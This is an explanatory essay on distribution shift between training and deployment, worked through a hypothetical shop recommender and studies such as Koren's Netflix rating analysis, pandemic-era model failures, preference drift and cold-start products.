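# Distribution shift between training and deployment, explained through a product recommender

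## What a recommender learns from, and what it assumes

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced a machine learning model's training data and the conditions in which the model is later used. It arises in medicine, lending, spam filtering, and almost anywhere else that a model trained on old records makes predictions about new cases. An online shop's recommender is a simple example. It is a model that scores products for a customer and shows the highest-scoring ones. It learns from a log of which products the shop showed to whom, and what each customer clicked or bought. By deployment, when the trained model starts choosing products for real customers, those customers may want different things, and the catalogue may include products that aren't in the log.

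Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, uses product recommendation as his example of training data that don't represent deployment, because shops introduce new products and preferences for some items change from day to day. He was asking why people want models they can understand, and he attributed part of that demand to this kind of mismatch. The effect of the mismatch on a recommender depends on what it learned and on the assumptions behind its training.

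### From a log to training data

Each row of a log describes one occasion on which a customer saw a product. Part of the row holds what the shop knew at that moment, such as who the customer was, which product appeared and what the customer had looked at earlier. Statisticians call these covariates, machine learning researchers call them features, and both write them together as x. The rest of the row holds the response, y, which in the simplest case is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. *Inherit4Rec* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement in an industrial system of the kind that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, runs. There x contains features of the user, the item, the context and the sequence of past behaviour, and y contains feedback such as clicks, views and conversions (purchases, for example). The rows arrive as a stream, and the model trains on successive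 time windows.

A log has rows only for products that the shop showed, so if a customer would have liked a lunchbox but never saw one, the log doesn't record it. Once a model chooses what to show, its choices also shape the data for its next version. The simplest starting case is therefore a shop that has no recommender yet.

A hypothetical shop sells two products, a backpack and a lunchbox, to students and parents. Throughout August, it randomly picks which product to recommend on each visit. Its log follows.

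| August | Share of visits | Click rate for the backpack | Click rate for the lunchbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Parents | 40% | 5% | 6% |

Because the display was random, students and parents each saw the two products equally often, so the differences in the table come from the customers rather than from the shop's decisions about whom to show what. x has four possible values, one for each pairing of customer type and product. A model trained on enough rows will closely estimate all four click rates. If it then shows each customer the product with the higher rate, students will see the backpack and parents the lunchbox. With August's customers, this would get clicks on 8.4% of visits (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 6%), compared with 8% for showing everyone the backpack and 6% for showing everyone the lunchbox.

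### Training and the test score

A real recommender has to handle far more than four values of x, and most customer-product pairs occur once or never, so counting clicks in each cell doesn't work. Training instead searches a family of functions for one whose predictions are close to the recorded responses.

The classic account of that search is Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, a paper of the early 1990s. A loss function L(y, f(x)) measures the discrepancy between the response y and the prediction f(x). The shop would like a function with a small expected loss over every case that might come along:

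R(f) = the average of L(y, f(x)) when x and y follow the distribution P(x, y)

Nobody knows P(x, y), so training uses the n rows it has:

E(f) = (1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

Vapnik calls R the risk and E the empirical risk. Replacing R with E is sound if E comes close to R across the whole family of functions as n grows. His bounds on the gap tighten as the number of rows rises relative to the family's capacity, which is roughly the variety of patterns its functions can fit.

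A low loss on the training rows proves little by itself, since a flexible enough function can reproduce the rows it learned from. Developers therefore hold back some of the recorded data and compute the model's accuracy on it, which is called the test score. Lipton notes that people typically split the data at random. For example, the shop might shuffle its August rows, train on four-fifths of them and test on the rest.

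Even a model that has learned the backpack rates exactly still has some loss. For a student, it predicts 0.10. With squared error, the loss is (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81 when the student clicks and 0.10² = 0.01 when the student does not, which averages to 0.09 over many students. The average is 0.0475 for parents and 0.073 for August's mix of the two. No other model using the same features could have a lower expected loss. The remaining loss comes from chance in individual clicks, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that even this uncertainty depends on the data, since part of it might become predictable if the shop recorded more about its customers.

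### The identical-distribution assumption

All of this assumes, as Vapnik states, that the values of x come independently from a fixed but unknown distribution P(x), and that each response y comes from a fixed but unknown conditional distribution P(y|x). Textbooks shorten this to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed.

Independence means that one row carries no information about the chance events in another. This is doubtful for a parent who visits ten times in a week, because those ten rows share one person's habits. The other half of the assumption is that all cases, in deployment as well as in the log, follow the same distribution. Vapnik's bounds hold whatever that distribution looks like, but they don't cover a second distribution. Ten times as many August rows would give the shop a much more precise estimate of August's click rates, but if October differs, the extra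 rows would do nothing to narrow the difference.

The random split cannot expose this kind of failure, which is why Gruber and colleagues insist on separating testing from deployment. In testing, y is already recorded, and randomly dividing one dataset usually gives both parts the same distribution, so the shop's August test score measures how well the model predicts August data. In deployment, y is typically missing when the model makes its prediction, and the new cases may come from a different source or population.

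### Covariate shift and concept shift

To say how October might differ, it helps to break the joint distribution into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) is the frequency of each case, and P(y|x) is the probability of each response in that case. For the backpack in August, the probability that a visitor is a student who clicks is 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06, and the probability that a visitor is a parent who clicks is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The overall click rate is the sum of these, 8%.

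Distribution shift is any difference between the P(x, y) that produced the training data and the P(x, y) in deployment. In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not, so the mix of customers, products or situations is different but the response in each case is the same. In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same customer responds differently in the same situation, whether or not the mix also changes. Gradual concept shift is often called concept drift. Zhang and colleagues apply the same factorisation, P(x)P(y|x), to recommendation streams. In their account, changes in the user population, the candidate items and the policy that decides what users see can change P(x), while evolving interests and feedback patterns can change P(y|x).

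These terms come from outside research on recommenders. The usual reference for covariate shift is Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Shimodaira had in mind sample surveys and designed experiments, where the covariates in the observed sample follow a different distribution from those in the whole population. Machine learning researchers held a workshop on the problem at the 2006 NIPS conference, which led to a 2009 book on "dataset shift", another name for distribution shift, by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. Amos Storkey's opening chapter lists several further forms, including prior probability shift, in which the overall frequency of the responses changes, and sample selection bias, in which some unknown process keeps certain cases out of the data.

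The terminology for distribution shift has never been standardized, so it helps to check each paper's definitions. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) formally define concept shift as a change in P(y|x), but they use the term mainly for the arrival of new classes, as when a model trained to tell dogs from cats is shown a fox. In a product recommender, the term would then cover both customers changing their minds and new products being added.

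New stock changes P(x), because the product is part of x. A water bottle added to the catalogue in October is a value of x that had zero probability in August. If responses to the older products hold steady, this is a covariate shift under the strict definition. Even so, no August customer saw the bottle, so the log contains no responses from which to estimate P(y|x) for it. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, make the general point that one can compare responses before and after a shift only at values of x that are reasonably common in both periods. Scoring a product or customer with little or no history is a separate difficulty, known as the cold start problem.

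### The shop in October

Suppose the shop now shows the backpack to everyone, so that only the customers can vary. The table compares August with two possible Octobers.

| Backpack shown to everyone | Students' share of visits | Students' click rate | Parents' click rate | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 60% | 10% | 5% | 8.0% |
| October, new mix only | 30% | 10% | 5% | 6.5% |
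| October, new mix and new taste | 30% | 4% | 5% | 4.7% |

In the milder October scenario, term has begun, and students make only 30% of the visits and parents 70%. The overall click rate drops to 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 5% = 6.5%. A model that predicts 10% for students and 5% for parents is still right about both, and its recommendations of the backpack for students and the lunchbox for parents still hold, though a manager watching the overall rate might conclude that the model has gone stale. The squared error also falls, from 0.073 to 0.060, even though the predictions haven't changed, because parents click less often and their clicks vary less by chance.

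The prediction for a given x holds regardless of how common that x has become. Storkey, in the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, explains why with the example of smoking and lung cancer. A public smoking ban may change how many people smoke and how much, but, passive smoking aside, it does not change the risk for a person with given habits.

This holds only if the model can express the separate rates. A model that stores a single rate for the backpack would learn 8% in August and be wrong in October, even though no customer had changed. Shimodaira showed more generally that, with a correctly specified model, ordinary fitting is the best choice in the limit of large samples. With a misspecified model, it is better to weight each observation by how common its x is in the target population relative to the sample.

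In the harsher October scenario, the students' taste also changes, and their click rate for the backpack falls to 4%. The overall rate is now 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 5% = 4.7%. The model still predicts 10% for students, two and a half times the true rate. If students still click the lunchbox at 6%, this error makes the model show them the product they are less likely to click. Its August policy would earn clicks on 5.4% of October visits, less than the 6% the shop could get by dropping the model and showing everyone the lunchbox.

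Between August and this second October, the backpack's click rate fell by 3.3 points. If we change the visitor mix first, the rate falls from 8.0% to 6.5%, and the students' new taste then lowers it to 4.7%, so the mix accounts for 1.5 points and taste for 1.8. The split depends on the order of the steps. If we change taste first, the rate falls 3.6 points to 4.4%, and the new mix then raises it by 0.3, because parents are now more likely than students to click on the backpack. The 1.8 figure is the number of clicks the shop lost per hundred October visits because students' taste changed.

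Cai and colleagues compare responses on a shared mix, which avoids favouring either period by giving most weight to values of x that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of case x before and after the shift, its weight in the shared mix is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). For the shop, this yields 44% students and 56% parents. The method was designed to divide up a rise in a model's average loss, but the same steps work on click rates. Moving from August's mix to the shared one lowers the click rate by 0.8 points, changed taste lowers it by 2.64, and moving on to October's mix raises it by 0.14. Taste is the larger cause under all of these conventions, though its effect ranges from 1.8 to 3.6 points.

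The division matters because different causes need different fixes. Cai and colleagues used census data to train a model to predict employment in West Virginia, where it was 70% accurate, and then applied it in Maryland, where it was 61% accurate. If accuracy fell only because Maryland has more of the kinds of people whose employment was already hard to predict, reweighting the old data may help. If people with the same features have different chances of having a job in the two states, the developers need new data from Maryland or better features.

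Better features can change which kind of shift a shop is facing. If the shop had never recorded which visitors were students and which were parents, the milder October would have looked like concept shift, because the click rate for the same x, "a visitor sees a backpack", fell from 8% in August to 6.5% in October. A missing feature might also explain the fall in the students' rate. Suppose that by October 60% of the student visitors had already bought a backpack and never clicked on another, while the remaining 40% clicked at the old rate of 10%. The students' average would be 4%, and a log with a column for past purchases would show that the mix of students had changed while the click rate within each group had stayed the same. Gruber and colleagues treat such missing columns as an unobserved variable z. P(y|x) is an average over z, so it can change when the distribution of z changes among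 customers with the same x. In principle, the shop could keep recording variables that affect clicks until P(y|x) stopped changing, but Gruber and colleagues concede that this has little practical value, since people rarely know what all those variables are, and measuring them is even harder.

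## How customers' preferences change

In the worse of the shop's two Octobers, students click on the backpack 4% of the time and the lunchbox 6%, so a model that still shows them the backpack loses 2 clicks per 100 student visits. The loss is the same whatever caused the change, but how long it lasts depends on the cause. The August log will be useful again next August if students bought their bags before term, but not if they have permanently lost interest in this backpack.

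*Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) separates changes that affect the whole population, such as holidays and new products, from changes specific to each customer. The paper is about movie ratings, but most of its distinctions also apply to the shop.

| Kind of change | How fast | Who changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season | Over weeks, returning each year | Most customers together | Students want backpacks in August but not in October |
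| Shock | Within days | Most customers together | Schools close and students stop buying backpacks |
| Drift in taste | Over months or years | Each customer separately | A student gradually comes to prefer shoulder bags |
| Rating habits | Within a day or over years | Usually one customer | A parent who once gave a decent lunchbox 4 stars now gives it 3 |
| Shared account | From one visit to the next | Whoever is using the account | A parent shops on a student's account |

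An account's preferences can appear to change even when nobody's have. Suppose a student and a parent share an account, and both keep their August click rates. In August the student makes 90% of the visits, so the account's click rate for the backpack is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 5% = 9.5%. In October the student makes 10% of the visits, and the rate falls to 5.5%. Both people click on the lunchbox 6% of the time, so the lunchbox is now the better product for the account. The log doesn't record which person made each visit, so this is another case of the unobserved variable that Gruber and colleagues describe. Koren partly addresses the problem by assuming that visits close together in time usually come from the same person, and by letting the account's preferences vary over time.

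Rating habits matter only to shops that collect ratings. In Koren's example, a customer who once gave 3 stars to express a neutral opinion now gives 3 stars to express a poor one. People also rate things relative to other things they rated recently. If a customer marks every product down by one star, the order of the products stays the same, and so should the recommendations. A model that doesn't adjust for the new habit may treat the lower ratings as a dislike of the products the customer happened to rate most recently.

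Seasonal changes can be very large. On Cyber Monday 2026, the online sale day after Thanksgiving weekend, US online sales of personal hygiene products were 320% above their average October level, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). In electronics, the most expensive goods' share of units sold rose by 67%. Part of this rise was a response to discounts, which reached 32% on electronics that day. In a log without a price column, it would look like a sudden change in customers' tastes.

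### Koren's study of Netflix ratings

Netflix released over 100 million dated ratings for a public contest to improve its recommendations. About 480,000 customers had given these ratings, from 1 to 5 stars, to 17,770 movies between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. The average customer had rated 208 movies on 40 different days, which left little evidence of how each person's taste changed. Across all customers, the mean rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6 in early 2004, and movies received higher ratings the longer they had been in the data.

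Koren measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. He tested the predictions for each customer on ratings that came later than that customer's training data. Small reductions in RMSE took a lot of work in this contest. Netflix's own system, Cinematch, had an error of 0.9514, and the winning team needed almost three years to reach 0.8554, according to a later version of Koren's paper in *Communications of the ACM*.

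He began with a baseline that ignores whether a particular movie suits a particular customer:

b(t) = mean rating + user bias(t) + item bias(t)

The user bias is how far above or below average a customer tends to rate movies, and the item bias is how far above or below average a movie's ratings tend to be. In Koren's example, the mean rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 stars higher than the average movie, and a critical customer named Joe rates movies 0.3 stars lower than the average customer. The baseline predicts that Joe will give *Titanic* 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

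The (t) means that both biases can depend on the date. For movies, Koren divided the six years into 30 periods of about ten weeks and gave each movie a separate adjustment in each period. Customers needed finer treatment, because they can change from day to day, but most of them had too few ratings for a separate estimate in every period. He gave each customer's bias three parts:

user bias(t) = constant + slope × dev(t) + adjustment for day t

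Here dev(t) is the number of days between the rating and the customer's average rating date, raised to the power 0.4, with a minus sign if the rating came before that date. Because of the exponent, doubling the number of days increases the adjustment by only 32%. The slope captures gradual drift, and the last term captures effects specific to a single day.

| Baseline | RMSE |
|---|---|
| No time effects | 0.9799 |
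| Movie biases vary by period | 0.9771 |
| Customer biases also drift gradually | 0.9731 |
| Customer biases also vary by single days | 0.9605 |

The single-day terms account for about 65% of the total improvement. Koren also tried replacing the steady drift with a flexible curve, which helped when there were no single-day terms (0.9714) but barely helped once he added them (0.9603). Much of the apparent change in opinion in these data therefore lasts no longer than a day. Koren noticed that a customer's ratings on one day tend to cluster around a single value. He suggested that this could reflect the customer's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or a different member of the household, but the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

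Another term lets the strength of each customer's response to a movie's general popularity vary by day, and lowers the error to 0.9555. That is close to Cinematch's error, even though the model still contains nothing about which customers like which kinds of movies. Much of the variation in ratings therefore has little to do with choosing movies for a customer. A customer's bias adds the same amount to the predicted rating of every movie, so a better estimate of it reduces RMSE without changing which movie ranks first for that customer.

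### Letting taste itself change

To model taste, Koren used embeddings, which are lists of learned numbers that stand for customers and products inside a model. Each movie has a list q and each customer has a list p of the same length. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results gives the match between them, which the model adds to the baseline:

predicted rating = b(t) + match between q and p(t)

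One number in a movie's list might roughly correspond to how much the movie is a comedy, and the matching number in a customer's list to how much the customer likes comedies, though many of the numbers have no obvious meaning. Koren let every number in the customer's list change in the same way as the customer's bias, with a constant, a gradual drift and a single-day adjustment. The model can then represent a fan of psychological thrillers becoming a fan of crime dramas. He kept the movies' lists fixed, reasoning that a movie doesn't change.

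The standard version of this model, without time effects, is called SVD. A stronger version, SVD++, also uses which movies a customer chose to rate, regardless of the ratings they gave. Koren's timeSVD++ adds time effects to SVD++. With 200 numbers per list, the RMSE fell from 0.9009 for SVD to 0.8911 for SVD++ and 0.8799 for timeSVD++, so the second improvement was slightly larger than the first. With only 20 numbers per list, timeSVD++ had an RMSE of 0.8891, which was still lower than that of SVD++ with 200.

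Only part of this improvement should be attributed to changing taste. The comparison adds time effects to the biases and the customers' embeddings together, and the baseline results suggest that adding them to the biases alone brings a considerable improvement.

Koren then used a fitted model to investigate the jump in ratings in early 2004. People who had been rating movies since before 2003 began to give higher ratings, so he rejected the explanation that newcomers were less demanding than Netflix's early customers, even though most customers had given their first rating in 2004 or later. Netflix's suggestions drove 60% of its rentals, so ratings might have risen because it had become better at matching people with movies. Or people might have begun to rate everything more generously, for example because Netflix had changed the label for 5 stars from something like "superb movie" to "loved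 it", although Koren had no evidence of such a change.

To compare these explanations, Koren split the model's predictions into the baseline and the match. The match rose steadily from early 2004, while the baseline jumped once at about that time. Both explanations therefore seem to be partly right. Better matching is a covariate shift, because customers are now rating a different selection of movies, while more generous rating of the same movies is a concept shift. Koren couldn't identify what had caused the jump in the baseline, and said that this might require information from outside the ratings. His split also assumes the model separated the two components correctly, since nobody can observe either directly.

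The same method gave a clearer result for older movies. As movies aged, the match kept improving, but the baseline rose only between 1,000 and 1,500 days. The 2004 jump could have caused that rise, because every movie more than 1,500 days old had been through it. In the about 44 million ratings of movies older than that, the match still improved with age, but the baseline no longer rose. Koren concluded that older movies probably aren't better. People will try a new movie that doesn't particularly suit them, but they choose an old one more carefully.

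### Why old ratings still helped

Koren tried to account for changing tastes by giving old ratings less weight, testing various rates of exponential decay on two kinds of model. Predictions improved as the decay slowed and were best with no decay.

The shop has so few rows of data per customer that discounting old ones does more harm than good. Many old preferences persist, and a rating carries information about products as well as about the person who gave it. Suppose a customer bought a backpack and a lunchbox in the same week five years ago and has no children at school now. The purchase is a poor guide to what this customer wants today, but it's still evidence that the two products go together, which the shop can use for other customers.

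Koren's second model, which predicts a rating from the customer's ratings of similar movies, uses this distinction. It multiplies the influence of one rating on another by e^(−β × days), where days is the time between them and β is a rate learned for each customer. If β were 0.01, two ratings a week apart would keep 93% of their influence on each other, and two ratings a year apart less than 3%. But training gives equal weight to the error on every past rating, however old, so two ratings from the same week in 2001 still help the model learn which movies are related. With this decay and the other time effects, the error fell from 0.9002 to 0.8885.

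A model can estimate a customer's single-day adjustment for 3 March only from ratings the customer gave that day, so Koren sets the adjustment to zero for a new day. Many ratings in the Netflix test set fall on dates for which the customer has no other rating, so the single-day adjustments can't help directly there either, but including them still made the predictions more accurate.

Koren used single-day terms to keep temporary effects from distorting the estimates of lasting ones. For example, a customer might give 3 stars to five movies on ordinary days and 5 stars to three movies on one unusually good day. The average is 3.75, and a model without single-day terms would tend to predict something close to that next time. A model with them can attribute the extra 2 stars to the good day and predict about 3. Koren didn't try to forecast how preferences would change, which he thought too difficult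 with so little data per person.

He also looked for seasonal and day-of-week effects, but found none that were useful for prediction. That may be because movie ratings record how much people enjoyed something. A shop's log records what people needed at the time, so I would expect demand for backpacks to vary more than opinions of *Titanic*.

### The shock of spring 2020

Within days, the COVID-19 pandemic changed what large numbers of people bought. *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* (Will Douglas Heaven, *MIT Technology Review*, May 2020) lists the top ten search terms on Amazon.com for 12–18 April. All ten were for masks, cleaning products or paper products, including hand sanitizer, toilet paper and paper towels. Before the pandemic, the list regularly included phone cases, phone chargers and Lego. Nozzle, a consultancy that helps Amazon sellers with advertising,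 found that pandemic products had filled the top ten in several countries in less than a week at the end of February.

Some companies' models failed. A consultant whom Heaven interviewed said that a supplier of sauces and condiments to Indian retailers had an automated inventory system that couldn't handle bulk orders, and that a large streaming company had trouble with its recommendations after a sudden influx of subscribers. The factors that predicted a purchase also changed. Nozzle's chief executive said that the promised delivery time had become one of the best predictors of whether someone who clicked on an ad would buy the product. This is a concept shift, because the same customer now responded differently to the same ad.

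At Stitch Fix, an online clothing company, a model recommends clothes to human stylists, who decide what to send. This routine step served as a safeguard when customers' preferences changed. Fortune (2020) reported that the model fell behind and the stylists had to anticipate what people would like.

The best numbers come from a model that Instacart, a grocery delivery company, used to predict what stores had in stock rather than what customers preferred. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% because it had learned from normal times and people were now stockpiling goods they usually bought only occasionally. Instacart cut its training data from several weeks to at most ten days, and accuracy recovered to about 85% by June. It had also started updating its predictions every hour instead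 of every three hours and had retuned the model's settings, so the shorter window may not explain the whole recovery.

Old data is worth keeping when it describes something that lasts and new data is scarce. This explains why Instacart's decision differed from Koren's advice. Instacart was predicting whether an item would be on the shelf that day, from records covering hundreds of millions of items. After panic buying began, the previous month's records were a poor guide, and ten days of records still supplied plenty of data. Koren was trying to learn the tastes of people with a couple of hundred ratings each, and much of their old behavior was still informative.

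Most of the other evidence from that spring is companies' and consultants' own accounts, which disagree about how bad things were. Pactera Edge, a consultancy, said "automation is in tailspin". Featurespace, which makes fraud-detection software, told Heaven that it had needed to adjust only for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools. Its founder, David Excell, explained that people were mostly doing less of what they did before, and had cut back on the expensive or unfamiliar purchases that look suspicious.

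### Measuring drift in individual customers

It's harder to measure how much one person's preferences change in ordinary times. In *SIFT*, Dabriwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which search filters Airbnb guests use, such as a pool or a minimum number of bedrooms. They compared two separate twelve-month periods for each guest, so that seasonal differences would cancel out. The guest's most-used filter changed in 60–65% of cases, and on average only 2.65 of the top five filters were the same in both periods. Some changes are easy to explain. Several guests raised the minimum number of beds or bedrooms, and the crib filter could become a guest's most-used filter after a year of no use.

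Dabriwal and colleagues argue that guests' choice of filters changes much faster than the filters' usefulness. The share of searches using a given filter that ended in a booking changed by 24.2% on average, weighted by how often guests used each filter. But the percentage of guests who changed their favorite filter and the percentage change in a booking rate are different quantities, so comparing them doesn't establish which changed faster. A guest who searches only a few times a year might also have a different favorite by chance, or because one trip was for work and the next was with children.

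Users of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, seem to stay with one interest for a while and then move to another. *Preference-Drift-Aware Subsequence Learning and Hierarchical Context Fusion for Long-Sequence Generative Recommendation* (2026) analyzed the histories of 4,997 of them. Items next to each other in a user's history had an average similarity of 0.630, compared with 0.444 within stretches of 20 items, 0.238 when each user's history was shuffled, and 0.112 for random pairs of items. The gap between 0.238 and 0.112 probably reflects interests that last throughout a person's history. Some of the similarity between neighboring items may come from Taobao itself, if it responds to a click by showing similar items.

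*MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) reports much more extreme drift among 99,355 people who reviewed electronics, clothing, shoes and jewelry on Amazon. Bae compared the categories of the products that each person reviewed in adjacent months. On a scale from 0 (the same mix of categories) to 1 (no category in common), the average difference was 0.795. But few people review many products in a month, and someone who reviews only headphones in May and only shoes in June scores 1, even if they have wanted both all year. Bae also found that 92.2% of the items in a given period were new to the person, which is unsurprising because people rarely buy the same product twice. Removing the division into months from Bae's own model barely reduced the quality of its rankings, from 0.0643 to 0.0633. Monthly changes in category therefore seem to be a poor measure of how much taste changes.

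### Shopping with AI assistants

A growing number of visitors also reach shops through AI services. Adobe counts visits that begin with a click on a link in an AI chat service or browser. On Cyber Monday 2026, US shops had 91% more of these visits than a year earlier. They were 72% more likely than other visits to end in a purchase, up from 17% in 2025. Their purchase rate relative to other visits had therefore risen by about 47% (1.72 / 1.17), and a model that had learned the 2025 difference would predict too few purchases from them.

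Other data suggest the opposite. Quantum Metric, an analytics company, found that 3.01% of visits from AI services ended in a purchase in the five days before Cyber Monday, compared with 3.82% of all visits to retailers, according to etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026). Adobe doesn't give the share of visits that come from AI services, and it sells a product for tracking how brands appear in AI answers, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026). Even if Adobe's figures are right, the people who used AI to shop in 2026 may differ from the smaller group who did so in 2025, so the figures could have changed without anyone changing their behavior.

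In these visits, a person still decides what to buy. Few shoppers have let an AI agent buy something for them. Salesforce, a business software company, put the share at about 8% in November 2026, according to KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*.

The evidence on what agents choose comes mainly from experiments. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), researchers gave shopping tasks to people and to agents playing the part of customers, and an agent and a person picked exactly the same product in only 1.3% of cases. That figure means little without a comparison between humans, because two people might also rarely agree in a large catalogue. The agents also put something in the cart in 76 of 80 sessions when they were free to buy nothing, which is a clearer sign of difference. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) varied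 prices, ratings and psychological nudges in a test shop and found that each substantially changed what agents chose. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), researchers offered agents the same eight products in random positions, and the products' market shares depended heavily on which AI model was shopping. Agents built on newer models may behave differently.

An AI agent that shops on a customer's account affects a recommender's data much as another member of the household would. Unless the log records who made each choice, the customer's taste will seem to change when the agent takes over. It could seem to change again when the agent's developer replaces the underlying AI model, this time for all of the agent's customers at once.

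## What happens when new products arrive

In October the shop starts selling a pen for writing on tablets. No customer has seen it yet, so the log has no data on whether students would click on it more often than on the lunchbox, but a recommender still has to give it a score.

### Why a new product ranks low

Many recommenders score a product by taking the inner product of the customer's embedding and the product's embedding, which is also how Koren's model calculates the match. Embeddings of two numbers each are enough to fit the shop's August click rates. A student's embedding is (2, 1), a parent's is (1, 2), and the scores are click rates in percent.

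| Product | Embedding | Score for a student | Score for a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | (5, 0) | 2 × 5 + 1 × 0 = 10 | 1 × 5 + 2 × 0 = 5 |
| Lunchbox | (2, 2) | 2 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 |
| Tablet pen, untrained | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Training adjusts these numbers to reduce the model's errors on the log. With squared error, each row moves only its own product's embedding, by an amount proportional to the error on that row times the customer's embedding. The log has no rows about the pen, so the pen's embedding keeps its starting values, which are usually small random numbers. Developers often add a penalty on large numbers, which would pull the pen's embedding to (0, 0). Either way, the pen's score contains no information about the pen. The shop doesn't show the pen, so the log gains no rows about it, and the next version of the model has the same problem.

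A baseline like Koren's helps a little because it gives a new product the score of an average product. But a shop with thousands of products shows each customer only a few, and an average product is rarely among them.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation*, measured the problem on Amazon toy reviews. They trained several recommenders on the first 90% of the interactions and tested them on the rest. One was SASRec, which builds a customer's embedding from their past choices and compares it with each product's embedding. The toy a customer chose was in SASRec's top ten 6.75% of the time if it had been in the training data, but only 0.12% of the time if it first appeared later. Ten toys picked at random from the catalogue of 11,924 would have included the right one 0.08% of the time.

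New customers were much less of a problem. For people absent from training who had one to ten past choices, SASRec's figure fell only from 6.72% to 4.18%. The products they had chosen were in the training data and so had trained embeddings.

### How new products affect old ones

A new product can also change how customers respond to the old ones. Suppose 6% of students click on the shop's lunchbox when it appears alone. When the shop shows a new insulated lunchbox beside it, two-thirds of those students click on the new one instead. The old lunchbox's click rate falls to 2%, though no student likes it less. If the log doesn't record which products appeared together, this drop looks like concept shift. New products can also increase demand for old ones, since a student who buys a tablet has a new reason to want a pen.

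Old items can also lose value because interest fades, even if nothing replaces them. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines both causes in Google Discover, a feed of web content with hundreds of millions of daily users. It calls replacement by newer information supersession. For example, a report that the baseball player Shohei Ohtani was weighing offers became stale when he signed with the Dodgers. It calls fading interest relevance decay. A guide to tonight's meteor shower, for instance, is of little use tomorrow even if nobody publishes a newer one.

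The researchers built a filter for each cause. The supersession filter compares an old item with a newer one on the same topic and predicts whether the newer one makes the old one stale. They used a large language model to label 1.1 million pairs of items, then trained a smaller model on those labels. On 550 pairs that people had rated, the smaller model caught 95% of the stale items, and 83.5% of the items it flagged were stale.

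The decay filter predicts, from an item's text, images and video, what share of its first 30 days of traffic will have arrived by a given age, from 12 hours to 14 days. It removes the item once the predicted share reaches 90%. If either filter flags an item, Discover drops it before it reaches the ranking model.

Complaints about stale items were too rare to compare within one experiment, so Bai and colleagues took items that gained or lost views when a filter was on and had five people rate each one. A useful filter should move views away from stale items.

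| Filter | Stale share of items that gained views | Stale share of items that lost views | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and engagement cutoffs | 4.00% | 4.10% | −0.10 ± 1.22 |
| Supersession | 1.68% | 5.87% | −4.19 ± 2.25 |
| Decay | 7.90% | 11.00% | −3.10 ± 2.56 |
| Supersession and decay | 4.33% | 11.24% | −6.91 ± 2.23 |

The two filters' combined effect is close to the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that they mostly catch different items. In a two-month comparison with users who had both filters off, the filters reduced dismissals by 0.16% and raised positive engagement by 0.26%. These changes are small, but Bai and colleagues had tuned the filters to reduce staleness without affecting engagement much.

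Over two years, complaints about stale items fell by 54.9%. Complaints about superseded items fell by 64.0% and those about decayed items by 34.4%, which implies that superseded items accounted for about 69% of the original complaints. These figures compare the end of the period with the time before deployment, not with a control group, so other changes to Discover could explain part of the fall. The filters missed items that faded slowly, because these never reached the 90% threshold. The supersession filter also had trouble with political commentary, where it's often unclear whether one article replaces another. Many of the remaining complaints were about items people had already seen.

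A shop would have to adapt this method. Neither filter uses information about the reader, which is reasonable for news but less so for products. A new tablet pen may replace the old model for people with the latest tablet, while everyone else still needs the old one. A 30-day traffic window could also lead the shop to drop the backpack in September, though students will want it again next August.

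### Predicting from content

To address cold start, a model can use what the shop knows about a product on its first day, such as its description, price and image. It can learn from older products how these features relate to clicks. If students have clicked on other school supplies more often than parents have, the model can predict the same for the pen.

This fails when a product's appeal depends on something the features leave out. For example, two pens can have almost the same description and price, though only one writes well. It also fails when the new product is unlike anything in the log. A shop that has sold only backpacks and lunchboxes has little evidence about electronics.

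Relying on content alone can also make predictions worse for older products. Singh, Vu and colleagues (2023) tested this on YouTube's video-ranking model in *Better Generalization with Semantic IDs*. The model gave each video an arbitrary ID and randomly assigned these IDs to a smaller number of embeddings, so a new video shared its embedding with unrelated older ones. When the researchers replaced the IDs with 2,048 numbers summarizing each video's sound and images, the model predicted clicks less accurately. They suspected it had been relying on what it had memorized about individual videos. Making the model up to twice as deep more than made up for the loss, including on videos introduced on the day of the test, but would have made it considerably more expensive to run.

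A recommender can instead rely on a product's embedding when the product has a history and on its description when it doesn't. Ordinary training doesn't prepare a model for this, because every product in the log has a history. The model can learn to depend on the embedding and mostly ignore the description, and it then does badly on the new pen, which has only a description.

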